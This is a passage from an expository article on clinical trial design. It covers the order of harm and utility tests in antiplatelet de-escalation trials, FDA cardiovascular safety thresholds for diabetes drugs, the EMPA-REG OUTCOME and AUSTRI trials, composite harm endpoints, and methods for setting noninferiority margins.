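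That claim would have had very little value for a typical patient, because the trial did not show the reduction in bleeding that was supposed to justify a possible loss of protection. Taking one pill fewer is convenient, and some patients can't tolerate aspirin, but the investigators did not design the trial around those advantages.

Some results within the noninferior composite were also worrying. *Research progress on de-escalation strategies of dual antiplatelet therapy*, a review of aspirin-free strategies, gives the rate of stent thrombosis, a clot in the stent, as 0.58% on prasugrel alone and 0.17% on both drugs. Unplanned repeat procedures were also more common on prasugrel alone. The American College of Cardiology's *Short and Optimal Duration of Dual Antiplatelet Therapy After Everolimus-Eluting Cobalt-Chromium Stent-3* (2023) reports that the trial met its noninferiority criterion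 but concludes that dropping aspirin straight after PCI brings no benefit and could do harm. Although prasugrel alone had passed the utility test, the investigators agreed that two drugs should remain standard (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, 2023).

### When both tests succeed

ULTIMATE-DAPT used a harm-first design. It enrolled 3,400 patients who had taken aspirin and a second drug for one month after PCI without a serious event, and gave them ticagrelor with either aspirin or a placebo for another 11 months. The trial required superiority on bleeding before testing noninferiority on the utility endpoint, with a margin of 2.5 points.

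The American College of Cardiology's *ULTIMATE-DAPT* reports bleeding in 2.1% of patients on ticagrelor alone and 4.6% on both drugs, a hazard ratio of 0.45 (0.30 to 0.66). This result allowed the investigators to test utility, which also succeeded, with major cardiovascular or cerebrovascular events in 3.6% and 3.7% of patients, respectively. They could therefore make the combined claim, as they could have if they had tested utility first.

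TARGET-FIRST, a European trial, used the opposite order in nearly 2,000 patients who were at low risk after a heart attack and had completed a month on two drugs without complications. The investigators tested noninferiority on a composite of adverse events and then superiority on bleeding, and both tests succeeded. The American College of Cardiology's *New Studies Explore Early Aspirin Withdrawal and Tailored Antiplatelet Strategies Following PCI* (2025) gives adverse event rates of 2.1% without aspirin and 2.2% with it, and bleeding rates of 2.6% and 5.6%, respectively.

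The next table replays all five trials in both orders.

| Trial | Less bleeding? | Utility noninferior? | Claim with harm first | Claim with utility first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULTIMATE-DAPT | Yes | Yes | Both | Both |
| TARGET-FIRST | Yes | Yes | Both | Both |
| NEO-MINDSET | Yes | No | Less bleeding | None |
| PREMIUM | Yes | No | Less bleeding | None |
| STOPDAPT-3 | No | Yes | None | Noninferiority |

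A "yes" means the interval met the usual criterion, even if the investigators did not formally run the test. The order of testing changes which claims are supported in the three trials that dropped aspirin within days of PCI, but not in the two that gave a month of aspirin before randomization. The order therefore matters most when the treatment is least promising, which researchers may not know beforehand.

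### Why not use one combined endpoint?

An endpoint that combines bleeding and cardiovascular events, which cardiologists often call net adverse clinical events, avoids the choice of order. It is attractive because patients care about both. In ULTIMATE-DAPT, the combined rate was 5.7% on ticagrelor alone and 8.2% on ticagrelor plus aspirin. Cardiovascular event rates were almost equal, so nearly all of the difference came from bleeding.

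Combining harm and utility into one total is a problem when they move in opposite directions. In PREMIUM, the group on prasugrel alone had 30 more deaths, strokes or heart attacks than the group on both drugs (124 vs. 94) but 31 fewer bleeds (61 vs. 92), so the totals were almost equal, at 185 and 186. The number of affected patients is probably lower, since some may have had both a bleed and a heart attack. A noninferiority test on the combined total, at the trial's margin of 1.50, would probably have succeeded.

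The same sum for NEO-MINDSET gives 152 events without aspirin and 175 with it. Giacoppo reports that the investigators' own net endpoint did not differ significantly between the groups.

A simple count of events treats a death and a nonfatal bleed as equal, and few patients would agree. Researchers can weight the events differently or rank them from worst to mildest, but then the result depends on the weights or ranking they choose. Two separate endpoints at least keep the trade-off visible.

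### Two pooled analyses in opposite orders

Researchers can disagree about the order even when they study the same drugs. Two analyses that combined patient records from several trials of ticagrelor without aspirin ranked the endpoints differently, although many researchers worked on both.

*Ticagrelor Monotherapy Versus Dual-Antiplatelet Therapy After PCI* (Valgimigli, Mehran and colleagues, 2021) pooled 14,628 patients from two trials, TWILIGHT and GLASSY. In GLASSY, an independent committee reclassified the events from part of the GLOBAL LEADERS trial. The researchers tested major bleeding (types 3 and 5) for superiority first and, if that succeeded, tested death, heart attack or stroke for noninferiority. *De-escalation to ticagrelor monotherapy versus 12 months of dual antiplatelet therapy* (Valgimigli, Hong and colleagues, 2024) pooled 24,407 patients from six trials. It tested death,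 heart attack or stroke first, major bleeding second and death from any cause third.

| | 2021 analysis | 2024 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Bleeding: hazard ratio 0.56 (0.41 to 0.75) | Death, heart attack or stroke: 0.91 (0.78 to 1.07) |
| Second test | Death, heart attack or stroke: 0.92 (0.76 to 1.10) | Bleeding: 0.43 (0.34 to 0.54) |
| Third test | None | Death: 0.76 (0.59 to 0.98) |
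| Noninferiority margin | Hazard ratio 1.25 | Hazard ratio 1.15 |

Every test succeeded, and swapping the order of bleeding and the ischemic composite would not have changed the conclusions of either analysis. The 2021 result would also have met the stricter 2024 margin.

Valgimigli and colleagues do not explain the new order in the 2024 paper. They come closest when they say that a shorter course of two drugs is desirable to reduce bleeding "but only if ischaemic risks are not increased". That is an argument for testing utility first, though they don't present it as one. They also mention STOPDAPT-2 ACS, in which clopidogrel alone failed the noninferiority test. That result may have made them more cautious about ischemic events, but this is a guess.

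Both the 2021 and 2024 analyses found fewer deaths on ticagrelor alone. For the 2021 analysis, Valgimigli and colleagues had planned no correction for multiple tests, and they called the finding exploratory. The longer testing sequence in 2024 included death, and its two-sided p-value of 0.034 was below the planned threshold of 0.05. They still called the evidence on death inconclusive, because a separate analysis of whether enough data had accumulated did not settle the question.

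The 2021 team finalized its protocol before the TWILIGHT database was locked, so it could not have chosen the order of the endpoints to fit TWILIGHT's final results. But the team already had the GLASSY data, which could have influenced the order.

### Grounds for choosing an order

Severity is the most intuitive reason for choosing which endpoint to test first. Death and heart attacks seem worse than most bleeds, so many people would test utility first in these trials. Testing an endpoint first prevents researchers from making a formal claim about the other endpoint alone, but it does not make the first test any stricter. Severity is therefore a reason to test utility first when a loss of utility could kill, as in PREMIUM, because nobody should be able to advertise fewer bleeds before ruling out an unacceptable increase in heart attacks. This reason is weaker if the harm endpoint contains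 only life-threatening bleeds, since the two endpoints are then closer in severity.

It is better to choose the order by how much each result matters without the other. Noninferiority matters little if the new option has no advantage, as in STOPDAPT-3, and this is a reason to test harm first. The reason to test utility first is that less bleeding matters little if the treatment no longer prevents heart attacks. Researchers who accept both reasons should require both results before making any claim. This doesn't make the combined claim harder to establish.

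Testing one endpoint first makes sense when its result has some value alone. For patients who have already had a serious bleed, a regimen that reduces bleeding may be worth having even if its protection against clots is uncertain, so a trial in these patients could reasonably test harm first. For patients with an ordinary bleeding risk and a new stent, a claim of reduced bleeding alone could mislead, so it is safer to test utility first or require both results. Testing utility first is also reasonable when noninferiority has value alone, for example because the new option is much cheaper.

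Choosing the order by likelihood of success is tempting and common, but it is the least principled approach. The NEO-MINDSET investigators planned for 80% power on utility and 88% on bleeding, the harm endpoint. If the tests are independent and the planning assumptions are correct, both succeed about 70% of the time in either order. The trial ends without a formal claim 20% of the time if utility is tested first and 12% of the time if harm is tested first. Researchers who want at least one formal claim will therefore put the test with the higher power first.

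### Putting the easy test first

Critics can object that a fixed order encourages sponsors to start with the test they expect to pass. In a trial of stopping a drug, that will often be the test for bleeding. The sponsor can then announce a successful primary endpoint even if the treatment fails the utility test.

The strength of the objection depends on the treatment's true effects. The table uses NEO-MINDSET's planned power to estimate the chance of at least one formal claim in three hypothetical scenarios. Each test uses a one-sided alpha of at most 0.025.

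| True effect of the new treatment | Harm first | Utility first |
|---|---|---|
| Less bleeding, no loss of utility | 88% | 80% |
| Less bleeding, utility loss equal to the margin | 88% | 2.5% |
| No less bleeding, no loss of utility | At most 2.5% | 80% |

The objection is sound, because a sponsor who tests harm first has an excellent chance of a positive headline for a treatment that loses too much utility (middle row). But a sponsor who tests utility first has a similar chance of one for a treatment with no advantage (bottom row). Each order nearly always blocks one kind of poor treatment but allows a partial claim for the other. If sponsors must show both results before promoting the treatment, they gain nothing from passing only the easy test.

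These trials don't show whether commercial sponsors behave this way. The Brazilian Ministry of Health funded NEO-MINDSET, and the trial's investigators started with the test that had less power. Abbott Medical Japan funded STOPDAPT-3, according to The Hospitalist, but both endpoints in that trial were co-primary. Neither pooled analysis had industry involvement. Finding out would require comparing many commercial and noncommercial trials with their original protocols.

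The test expected to be easy can also fail. The STOPDAPT-3 investigators expected less bleeding without aspirin but found almost no difference. The editorial on the trial suggests that the patients' high bleeding risk and the other anticlotting drugs given around the procedure outweighed any effect of aspirin.

Researchers can answer much of the objection by writing down, before they have data, why they chose the order and what they would recommend if only the first test succeeded. If they would not recommend the treatment on that result alone, they should require both tests to succeed.

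## Deciding what counts as passing the harm test

In the harm-first designs described so far, the new treatment had to cause less harm than the old one. That standard suits a treatment whose main appeal is fewer side effects, though it is too strict for a new diabetes drug that lowers blood sugar well but might damage the heart. Such a drug does not need to prevent heart attacks, as long as it does not cause many more of them, so researchers can use a noninferiority test on the harm endpoint.

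### Two kinds of harm gate

Both kinds of gate use the confidence interval for the harm endpoint's hazard ratio:

- a superiority gate opens if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 1;
- a noninferiority gate opens if the upper end is below a margin fixed in advance, such as 1.3.

An interval from 0.70 to 0.95 passes both, and one from 0.85 to 1.20 passes only the second.

The right harm test depends on why someone would choose the new option. When patients stop aspirin, the main advantage is less bleeding, so the investigators should have to show it. In STOPDAPT-3, the interval for bleeding ran from 0.75 to 1.20, which would have passed a noninferiority test with a margin of 1.3. The trial would then have passed both the harm and utility tests without showing any advantage.

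A noninferiority gate on harm makes the most sense when the next test is for *superiority* on utility, or when the new option has another clear advantage, such as a much lower price.

### Why a nonsignificant difference must not open the gate

A third possible rule, opening the gate whenever the study finds no significant increase in harm, is dangerous, as the history of salmeterol shows. Salmeterol is an inhaled asthma drug that keeps the airways open for hours. Stempel and colleagues (2016) describe an early trial that compared it with salbutamol, a shorter-acting drug. More patients died of asthma on salmeterol, but the difference was not significant. Significantly fewer salmeterol patients left the trial because of worsening asthma.

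Under this rule, salmeterol would have passed both the harm test and the next test. In a later trial, SMART, 13 patients on salmeterol and three on placebo died of asthma.

Small studies satisfy this rule most easily, as they do for utility. If a treatment doubles the rate of a serious harm, a study with 20 total events will miss the increase and open the gate about 66% of the time. With 200 events, the gate will open about 0.2% of the time. A noninferiority gate with a margin of 2.0 opens at most about 2.5% of the time in either study.

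### The FDA's thresholds of 1.8 and 1.3

The FDA's guidance for drug companies, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), set out a two-stage noninferiority gate. Companies could still get a type 2 diabetes drug approved by showing that it lowered HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. But cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death in these patients, so the FDA also wanted evidence that the drug did not raise cardiovascular risk too much.

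Companies were to compare cardiovascular events, including deaths, heart attacks and strokes, between the new drug and a control. The next step depended on the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval for the risk ratio.

| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | The company needs more data before applying, if necessary from a large safety trial |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug if its benefits justify the risk, but generally requires a further trial to show an upper end below 1.3 |
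| Below 1.3 | The company generally needs no further cardiovascular trial |

This requirement applied to the application as a whole rather than to the testing sequence within a single trial. Companies could pool their phase 2 and phase 3 trials, the mid-stage and late-stage studies before approval. The agency recommended including older and sicker patients, partly because they have more events. It also recommended having a committee classify the events without knowing which drug each patient had received.

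The two stages were a compromise between speed and certainty. A drug could reach patients while the data were still compatible with an increase of almost 80% in cardiovascular risk, but the company then had to estimate the risk more precisely.

The FDA added that an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if its confidence interval ended below 1.8. On the usual logarithmic scale, such an interval would have to start above 1.25, so the drug would pass the noninferiority test despite a statistically significant increase in risk. A similar condition on the estimate is worth considering for any harm gate with a generous margin.

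### How many events the test needs

The power of this test depends on the number of events, not directly on the number of patients. In a trial with two equal arms and a total of *D* events, the natural logarithm of the estimated hazard ratio has a standard error of about 2/√*D*. With a margin *M*, the test succeeds if

ln(estimated hazard ratio) + z<sub>alpha</sub> × 2/√*D* < ln *M*.

Here z<sub>alpha</sub> is 1.960 for a one-sided alpha of 0.025. If the new option truly adds no harm, the logarithm of the estimate varies around zero. For the test to succeed 90% of the time, ln *M* must be larger than the sum of two allowances, z<sub>alpha</sub> × 2/√*D* for the width of the interval and z<sub>beta</sub> × 2/√*D* for bad luck in the estimate, where z<sub>beta</sub> is 1.282. Setting ln *M* equal to that sum and solving for *D* gives

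*D* = 4(z<sub>alpha</sub> + z<sub>beta</sub>)² / (ln *M*)².

The numerator is about 42.0. The table gives the results for three margins. The last column uses an illustrative event rate of 2% of patients per year.

| Margin | Events needed | Highest observed hazard ratio that passes | Patient-years at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 1.32 | 4,400 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 6,100 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 30,550 |

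Tightening the margin from 1.8 to 1.3 requires five times as many events, which is why the FDA did not ask for the stricter result before approval. The third column also shows that passing is harder than the margin may suggest, since a trial with 611 events fails if the observed increase is 12%.

The formula assumes that the new option adds no harm. If it truly raises the event rate by 10%, a trial with 611 events has only about a 54% chance of passing, even though the increase is well within the margin.

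### EMPA-REG OUTCOME: from no added harm to a benefit

EMPA-REG OUTCOME tested the diabetes drug empagliflozin, which makes the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine. Zinman and colleagues (2015) report results for 7,020 patients in 42 countries, nearly all of whom already had cardiovascular disease. The investigators randomly assigned patients in equal numbers to one of two doses or a placebo, on top of their usual care. They pooled the two dose groups for the main analysis. Median follow-up was 3.1 years.

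The primary endpoint was cardiovascular death, nonfatal heart attack or nonfatal stroke. A key secondary endpoint added hospital admission for unstable angina. The investigators tested four hypotheses in order and would stop at the first failure.

| Step | Test | Hazard ratio (interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primary endpoint, noninferiority at 1.3 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) | Success |
| 2 | Key secondary endpoint, noninferiority | 0.89 (0.78 to 1.01) | Success |
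| 3 | Primary endpoint, superiority | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) | Success, p = 0.04 |
| 4 | Key secondary endpoint, superiority | 0.89 (0.78 to 1.01) | Failure, p = 0.08 |

The trial was planned as a safety test and ended with a claim of benefit. Because the tests followed a fixed order, alpha did not have to be split between them. Primary events occurred in 490 of 4,687 patients on empagliflozin (10.5%) and 282 of 2,333 on placebo (12.1%).

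The design required at least 691 events, more than the 611 in the table. Twice as many patients received empagliflozin as placebo, which changes the 4 in the formula to 4.5. The company had also included interim data in its application to the FDA, so the investigators lowered the one-sided alpha slightly, to 0.0249. With both changes, the formula gives about 688.

Noninferiority is hardly in doubt, because the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.99, is far below the margin of 1.3. A quarter of the patients stopped taking the study drug early, which could have made the groups look more alike, but an analysis limited to events within 30 days of the last dose gave consistent results. Superiority was established much more narrowly, with a p-value of 0.04 against a threshold of 0.0498, and neither dose reached significance alone.

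The most striking result was for cardiovascular death, which was outside the testing sequence. It occurred in 3.7% of patients on empagliflozin and 5.9% on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.62 (0.49 to 0.77). The p-value was below 0.001, but under the rules of the sequence the result is descriptive. It is still stronger evidence than the formal superiority claim, and a reader who looked only at the formal claims would underrate the drug.

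A hazard ratio also needs to be converted into a number of extra events. The placebo group had 43.9 primary events per 1,000 patient-years, so a true hazard ratio of 1.3 would have meant about 13 extra events per 1,000 patient-years, and a ratio of 1.8 would have meant about 35. In healthier patients, the same ratios would mean fewer extra events.

### What became of the thresholds

Companies completed many cardiovascular trials in response to the 2008 guidance. In October 2018, the FDA asked its outside advisers to discuss both thresholds and vote on the guidance. It announced a replacement in March 2020 (FDA, 2020).

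The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the earlier guidance, including its general requirement to rule out ratios of 1.8 and 1.3. The agency explained that no completed trial had found an increased risk of ischemic cardiovascular events and some had found a reduced risk. Its advisers wanted further trials after approval to depend on warning signs in a drug's own data rather than on one rule for every drug.

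The replacement sets minimum amounts of experience with the new drug instead:

- at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in phase 3 trials;
- at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years;
- at least 500 patients with moderate or severe kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over the age of 65.

The agency published this as a draft for comment, and its copy was still labeled a draft in March 2025. The thresholds of 1.8 and 1.3 are therefore a useful example of a harm gate but no longer a current recommendation.

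A study that meets a minimum exposure may still have too few events to rule out a given increase in harm. Suppose the control group also has 4,000 patient-years. If 2% of patients have an event each year, the 160 events give 90% power to rule out a ratio of about 1.67. If 1% do, the 80 events give the same power to rule out only a ratio of about 2.06 or more. The FDA allows for this by noting that a specific safety concern may still require a minimum number of events.

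It is hard to judge whether the old harm test was worthwhile. Nobody could have known the results in 2008, so trials that found no added harm were not necessarily wasteful, and the EMPA-REG OUTCOME investigators found a benefit they might otherwise have missed. But requiring tens of thousands of patient-years takes money and patients away from other questions. The agency's statement about the results covers only ischemic events, and its advisers stressed that other cardiovascular harms matter too.

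### AUSTRI: a safety test beside an efficacy test

After the salmeterol deaths, doctors wanted to know whether the drug was safe when patients inhaled it with a glucocorticoid, a drug that reduces airway inflammation. In 2010, the FDA asked four manufacturers to run large trials to find out. GSK, the maker of salmeterol, ran AUSTRI to meet the requirement.

The investigators randomly assigned patients aged 12 or over to 26 weeks of the glucocorticoid fluticasone, with or without salmeterol. The analysis covered 11,679 patients, all of whom had had a severe asthma attack in the previous year. The investigators excluded anyone with a history of life-threatening asthma.

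The harm endpoint was a patient's first asthma-related death, intubation (insertion of a breathing tube) or hospital admission. The noninferiority margin was 2.0, and the investigators planned for 87 events, as the formula implies. Stempel and colleagues give these results:

| Endpoint | Salmeterol and fluticasone | Fluticasone alone | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious asthma event | 34 of 5,834 | 33 of 5,845 | 1.03 (0.64 to 1.66) |
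| Severe asthma attack | 480 of 5,834 (8%) | 597 of 5,845 (10%) | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.89) |

The combination passed the harm test and reduced severe attacks. Serious events occurred in 67 patients, 20 fewer than planned, which cut the power from 90% to about 81%.

Serious events were rare, so even a margin that allows almost a doubling permits few extra events. The EU Clinical Trials Register's *Clinical Trial Results* (2016) gives the absolute difference as 0.2 extra patients with a serious event per thousand, with an interval from 2.6 fewer to 2.9 more. The combination prevented severe attacks in about 20 patients per thousand. For patients like those in the trial, this looks like a good trade-off even if the true difference is 2.9 more per thousand.

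AUSTRI resembles a harm-first design, but the published accounts do not describe a gate that makes the efficacy test conditional on the safety result. Stempel and colleagues call safety the primary objective and efficacy a secondary one, while the register lists both endpoints as primary. AUSTRI is therefore best read as parallel tests of safety and efficacy. A gate would not have changed the outcome, since the safety test succeeded.

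### Harms too rare to compare

Asthma deaths prompted the trial, but no patient in either group died of asthma. Researchers therefore cannot estimate a hazard ratio for these deaths, and neither kind of gate can be based on deaths alone. They can still calculate how common the harm might be.

If each of *n* patients has the same small probability *p* of the harm, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

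(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*, which is often called the rule of three. At the one-sided level of 0.025 used for the other tests here, ln 0.025 is about −3.7, so the bound becomes 3.7/*n*.

For the 5,834 patients on the combination, 3/*n* is about 5 asthma deaths per 10,000 over the 26 weeks. This is weak reassurance, because the rate in the two older salmeterol trials was similar. Stempel and colleagues report that those trials enrolled more than 50,000 patients and contributed 30 asthma deaths to a later meta-analysis, or fewer than 6 per 10,000. The comparison is rough because the trials ran under different conditions, but AUSTRI alone could not rule out a death rate close to the one that raised the safety concern. The investigators fairly call the absence of deaths "further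 evidence" of safety, though it is not proof.

Researchers can use the bound as a gate by requiring it to fall below a chosen absolute risk. To show with 95% confidence that a harm affects fewer than 1 patient in 10,000, they need about 30,000 patients and no events. A single event raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, which increases the number of patients needed to about 47,000. The result also applies only to people like those in the study, so AUSTRI's bound does not cover patients with life-threatening asthma, who are probably the most likely to die.

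### Composite harms

Because deaths were rare, the AUSTRI investigators combined them with more common events in a composite endpoint. Every patient with a serious event had been admitted to hospital, only two had been intubated and none had died, so in practice the composite measured admissions. The trial is good evidence about admissions, but it is evidence about deaths only if whatever raises the risk of death also raises the risk of admission. This is plausible but not certain for asthma.

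A composite can also conceal an increase in its worst component. The FDA warns in its guidance on multiple endpoints that a treatment may improve the less important events and worsen a more important one while the overall result stays favourable. With a noninferiority gate, the milder events don't even have to improve. In this invented trial, each arm has 10,000 patients and nobody has both kinds of event:

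| Event | Old treatment | New treatment | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 | 40 | 2.00 (1.17 to 3.42) |
| Mild | 380 | 380 | 1.00 (0.87 to 1.15) |
| Either | 400 | 420 | 1.05 (0.92 to 1.20) |

The new treatment doubles the severe events, and the increase is statistically significant. The composite still passes at a margin of 1.3 because the mild events outnumber the severe ones and pull the ratio towards 1. A company that wanted to pass could add more mild events to the definition. With a superiority gate, adding events that the treatment does not affect makes the test harder to pass, so a company has less reason to add them.

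The simplest protection is to combine only harms of similar severity. If that leaves too few events, researchers should at least report each component separately, as the FDA advises for all composites. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, strokes were slightly but not significantly more common on empagliflozin (3.5% against 3.0%). The composite fell mainly because there were fewer cardiovascular deaths, its most serious component, so the overall result is easier to trust than if mild events had driven it.

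### When several harms must all pass

Researchers can avoid mixing severe and mild harms by testing each separately and going on to test utility only if all the harm tests succeed. Because all must succeed, each test can use the full alpha of 0.025 without correction, as with co-primary endpoints. The tests can differ in kind. In a trial of stopping aspirin, for example, the investigators might require superiority on major bleeding and noninferiority on death from any cause.

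Requiring a treatment to pass every harm test makes a safe treatment more likely to fail. If each test has 90% power and the tests are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 81% with two tests, 73% with three and 59% with five. To keep the overall power at 90% with three harms and a margin of 1.3 for each, the trial would need about 830 events for each harm instead of 611. The loss of power is smaller if the harms are positively correlated.

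Lost power is a reason to keep the list of harms short. The FDA advises caution about using more than two co-primary endpoints for this reason, unless the additional ones are clinically very important. A harm reasonably belongs in the gate if an unacceptable increase in that harm alone would rule out using the treatment. Researchers can report the other harms descriptively.

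## Choosing the noninferiority margin for utility

A treatment that passes a utility test with a margin of 1.6 percentage points may fail with a margin of 0.8, so a claim of noninferiority means little without the margin. Researchers have to work out how much worse the new treatment could be and still do more good than no treatment, then decide how much of that loss patients should accept.

### The standard method: M1 and M2

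The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes the usual method for new drugs. Companies often compare a new drug with an established one because a placebo would be unethical. The guidance quotes ICH E10, an international guideline on choosing control groups, which considers a placebo generally inappropriate when an available treatment prevents death or irreversible harm. But without a placebo group, a trial cannot measure how well the established drug, called the comparator, is working. Researchers have to estimate this from older trials:

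1. They pool the older placebo-controlled trials to estimate the comparator's effect and its 95% interval.
2. They take the end of the interval closest to no effect. This cautious estimate of the comparator's whole effect is M1.
3. They decide how much of that effect the new drug must keep. The largest loss they would accept is M2, which normally becomes the trial's margin.

In an invented example, the older trials give a hazard ratio of 0.70 for the comparator against placebo, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.82. At the cautious end of that interval, the placebo event rate is 1/0.82, or 1.22, times the comparator's rate. Patients on a new drug that did nothing would have events at the placebo rate, so M1 is 1.22.

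Suppose the researchers want the new drug to keep at least half of the comparator's effect. They halve M1 on the logarithmic scale, because ratios multiply but their logarithms add. The logarithm of 1.22 is about 0.199, half of that is about 0.099, and converting back gives an M2 of 1.10. The table shows how they would interpret three possible results.

| Interval for the new drug against the comparator | Below M1 (1.22)? | Below M2 (1.10)? | Conclusion |
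|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.08 | Yes | Yes | The drug works and keeps at least half the effect |
| 0.94 to 1.17 | Yes | No | The drug works but may have lost more than half the effect |
| 0.97 to 1.29 | No | No | The trial does not show that the drug works |

M2 can never be larger than M1, even if doctors would consider a bigger loss unimportant. A drug that passed a test with a margin larger than M1 might be no better than a placebo.

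The FDA's example is warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Six placebo-controlled trials gave a pooled risk ratio of 0.361 (0.248 to 0.527), so M1 was 1.898, and keeping half the effect made M2 1.378. When the SPORTIF V trial compared a newer drug, ximelagatran, with warfarin, the risk ratio was 1.39 (0.91 to 2.12). The upper limit of 2.12 exceeds both margins, so the trial did not show that ximelagatran was noninferior to warfarin or better than a placebo.

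### Is M2 too subjective?

The drug industry objected to M2, which is a judgement, whereas M1 comes from data. In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, available from EFSPI (2025), European industry statisticians proposed that meeting M1 should be enough to show effectiveness. They pointed out that a placebo-controlled trial only has to show an effect greater than zero, and called the choice of M2 subjective and often poorly understood. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version did not offer a new definition.

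M2 is subjective, as the statisticians say, but dropping it would allow a new drug to lose nearly all of the comparator's benefit. The FDA points out that the trial has no placebo group because withholding that benefit would be unethical. The agency also cites a 1995 government policy that new treatments for life-threatening diseases should be as effective as approved ones.

In practice, the FDA applies M2 less strictly than M1. It may accept a trial that rules out a 52% loss when the plan was to rule out 50%, but would rarely accept one that fails to rule out M1.

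### When the comparator's old effect no longer holds

M1 is only useful if the comparator works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption. It can fail because the patients are different, because other treatments have improved or because doctors now define the disease differently. For example, the trials showing that ACE inhibitors reduce deaths from heart failure took place before beta blockers became standard treatment. The FDA says nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors have the same effect in patients who also take the newer drugs.

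Suppose the comparator in the invented example has become much less useful, with a true hazard ratio against placebo of 0.95. A new drug with 8% more events than the comparator is within the margin of 1.10. But its hazard ratio against placebo is 0.95 × 1.08, or about 1.03, so it is slightly worse than no treatment. A large enough trial would probably still show that it is noninferior to the comparator.

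Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect a difference between treatments if there is one. A trial lacks it if the comparator does not have its expected effect, or if poor conduct has reduced the observed difference between the groups. Even well-run trials of effective drugs for depression, anxiety and pain often lack assay sensitivity and fail to distinguish the drugs from a placebo. If two antidepressants perform equally well in such a trial, the reason may be that both worked or that neither did.

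The most reliable check is a third group that takes a placebo, where this is ethical. Without one, the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) asks companies to compare the new trial with the older ones on how patients on the comparator fared, who the patients were, how much data is missing and how often patients departed from the protocol. If the comparator performs differently than the researchers assumed, the margin may no longer be appropriate.

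Sometimes the older trials cannot support any margin. Six large trials tested aspirin against a placebo after a heart attack, and five of them found fewer deaths on aspirin. In the sixth and largest, AMIS, mortality was 10.9% on aspirin and 9.7% on placebo. The pooled risk ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08, which includes 1, so M1 does not exist. Leaving out AMIS would have produced a usable margin, but the FDA considers that invalid without a good clinical or scientific reason. The FDA concludes that researchers cannot use aspirin as the comparator in a noninferiority trial of deaths after a heart attack.

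### Fixed margins and the synthesis method

The method described so far is called the fixed-margin method because researchers use the older trials to set a single margin before the new trial starts. It is also called the 95-95 method because it uses one 95% confidence interval for the older trials and another for the new one. The synthesis method instead combines both sets of data in one calculation. Researchers specify what share of the comparator's effect the new drug must keep, but they do not set a margin in advance.

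The two methods can disagree about the same data. Suppose the new trial in the invented example finds a hazard ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.12. The fixed-margin test fails because 1.12 is above 1.10. The synthesis method tests whether the new drug keeps half of the comparator's estimated effect. Half the effect is 0.178 on the logarithmic scale. The standard errors are 0.060 for the new trial and 0.040 for half the old effect, which combine to √(0.060² + 0.040²), or 0.072. The synthesis test succeeds because the allowance for chance, 1.96 × 0.072 = 0.141, is less than 0.178.

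The fixed-margin method in effect adds the two standard errors, giving 0.100 instead of 0.072. This makes the test harder to pass, which gives some protection if the comparator has become less effective. The synthesis method lacks this protection, so the FDA recommends the fixed-margin method for ruling out M1 but accepts the synthesis method for M2.

Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes (2025), in *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives*, show that both methods are versions of one test. Let *x* be the estimated log hazard ratio of the new drug against the comparator, and *c* the older estimate for the comparator against placebo, with standard errors *s<sub>x</sub>* and *s<sub>c</sub>*. If the new drug must keep a share *k* of the effect, the test succeeds when

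*x* + (1 − *k*)(1 + λ)*c* + 1.96 × √(*s<sub>x</sub>*² + *u*²(1 − *k*)²(1 + λ)²*s<sub>c</sub>*²) < 0.

Here λ is the assumed change in the comparator's effect since the older trials, and *u* sets how much the uncertainty of those trials counts. The synthesis method assumes no change (λ = 0) and counts the uncertainty in full (*u* = 1). The fixed-margin method leaves out the uncertainty (*u* = 0) but assumes that the comparator has lost some of its effect, about 44% in the invented example.

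Olivas-Martinez and colleagues apply the test to a planned HIV prevention trial among women in sub-Saharan Africa. The comparator is long-acting cabotegravir, an injection that prevents an estimated 92.8% of infections (76.1% to 97.8%). The new product has to keep half of that effect. The table gives the trial size needed for 90% power if the new product prevents 95% of infections. The calculation treats the cabotegravir estimate as exact.

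| Method | Margin (hazard ratio) | Participants | Lowest true efficacy of cabotegravir at which false claims stay within 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | 3.12 | 5,766 | 92.8% |
| Odem-Davis | 2.21 | 9,510 | 84.4% |
| Fixed margin (95-95) | 2.05 | 11,012 | 85.0% |

The synthesis method needs about half as many participants as the fixed-margin method, but it tolerates no decline in cabotegravir's efficacy. The Odem-Davis method, a modified synthesis that assumes a 23% weaker effect, tolerates slightly more decline than the fixed margin with 1,500 fewer participants. This is only one planned trial, and the advantage depends on choosing a sensible value for the assumed decline. Still, it suggests that researchers who doubt constancy can sometimes get the fixed margin's protection with fewer participants by specifying how much they think the effect may have declined.

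### When half the effect is the wrong amount

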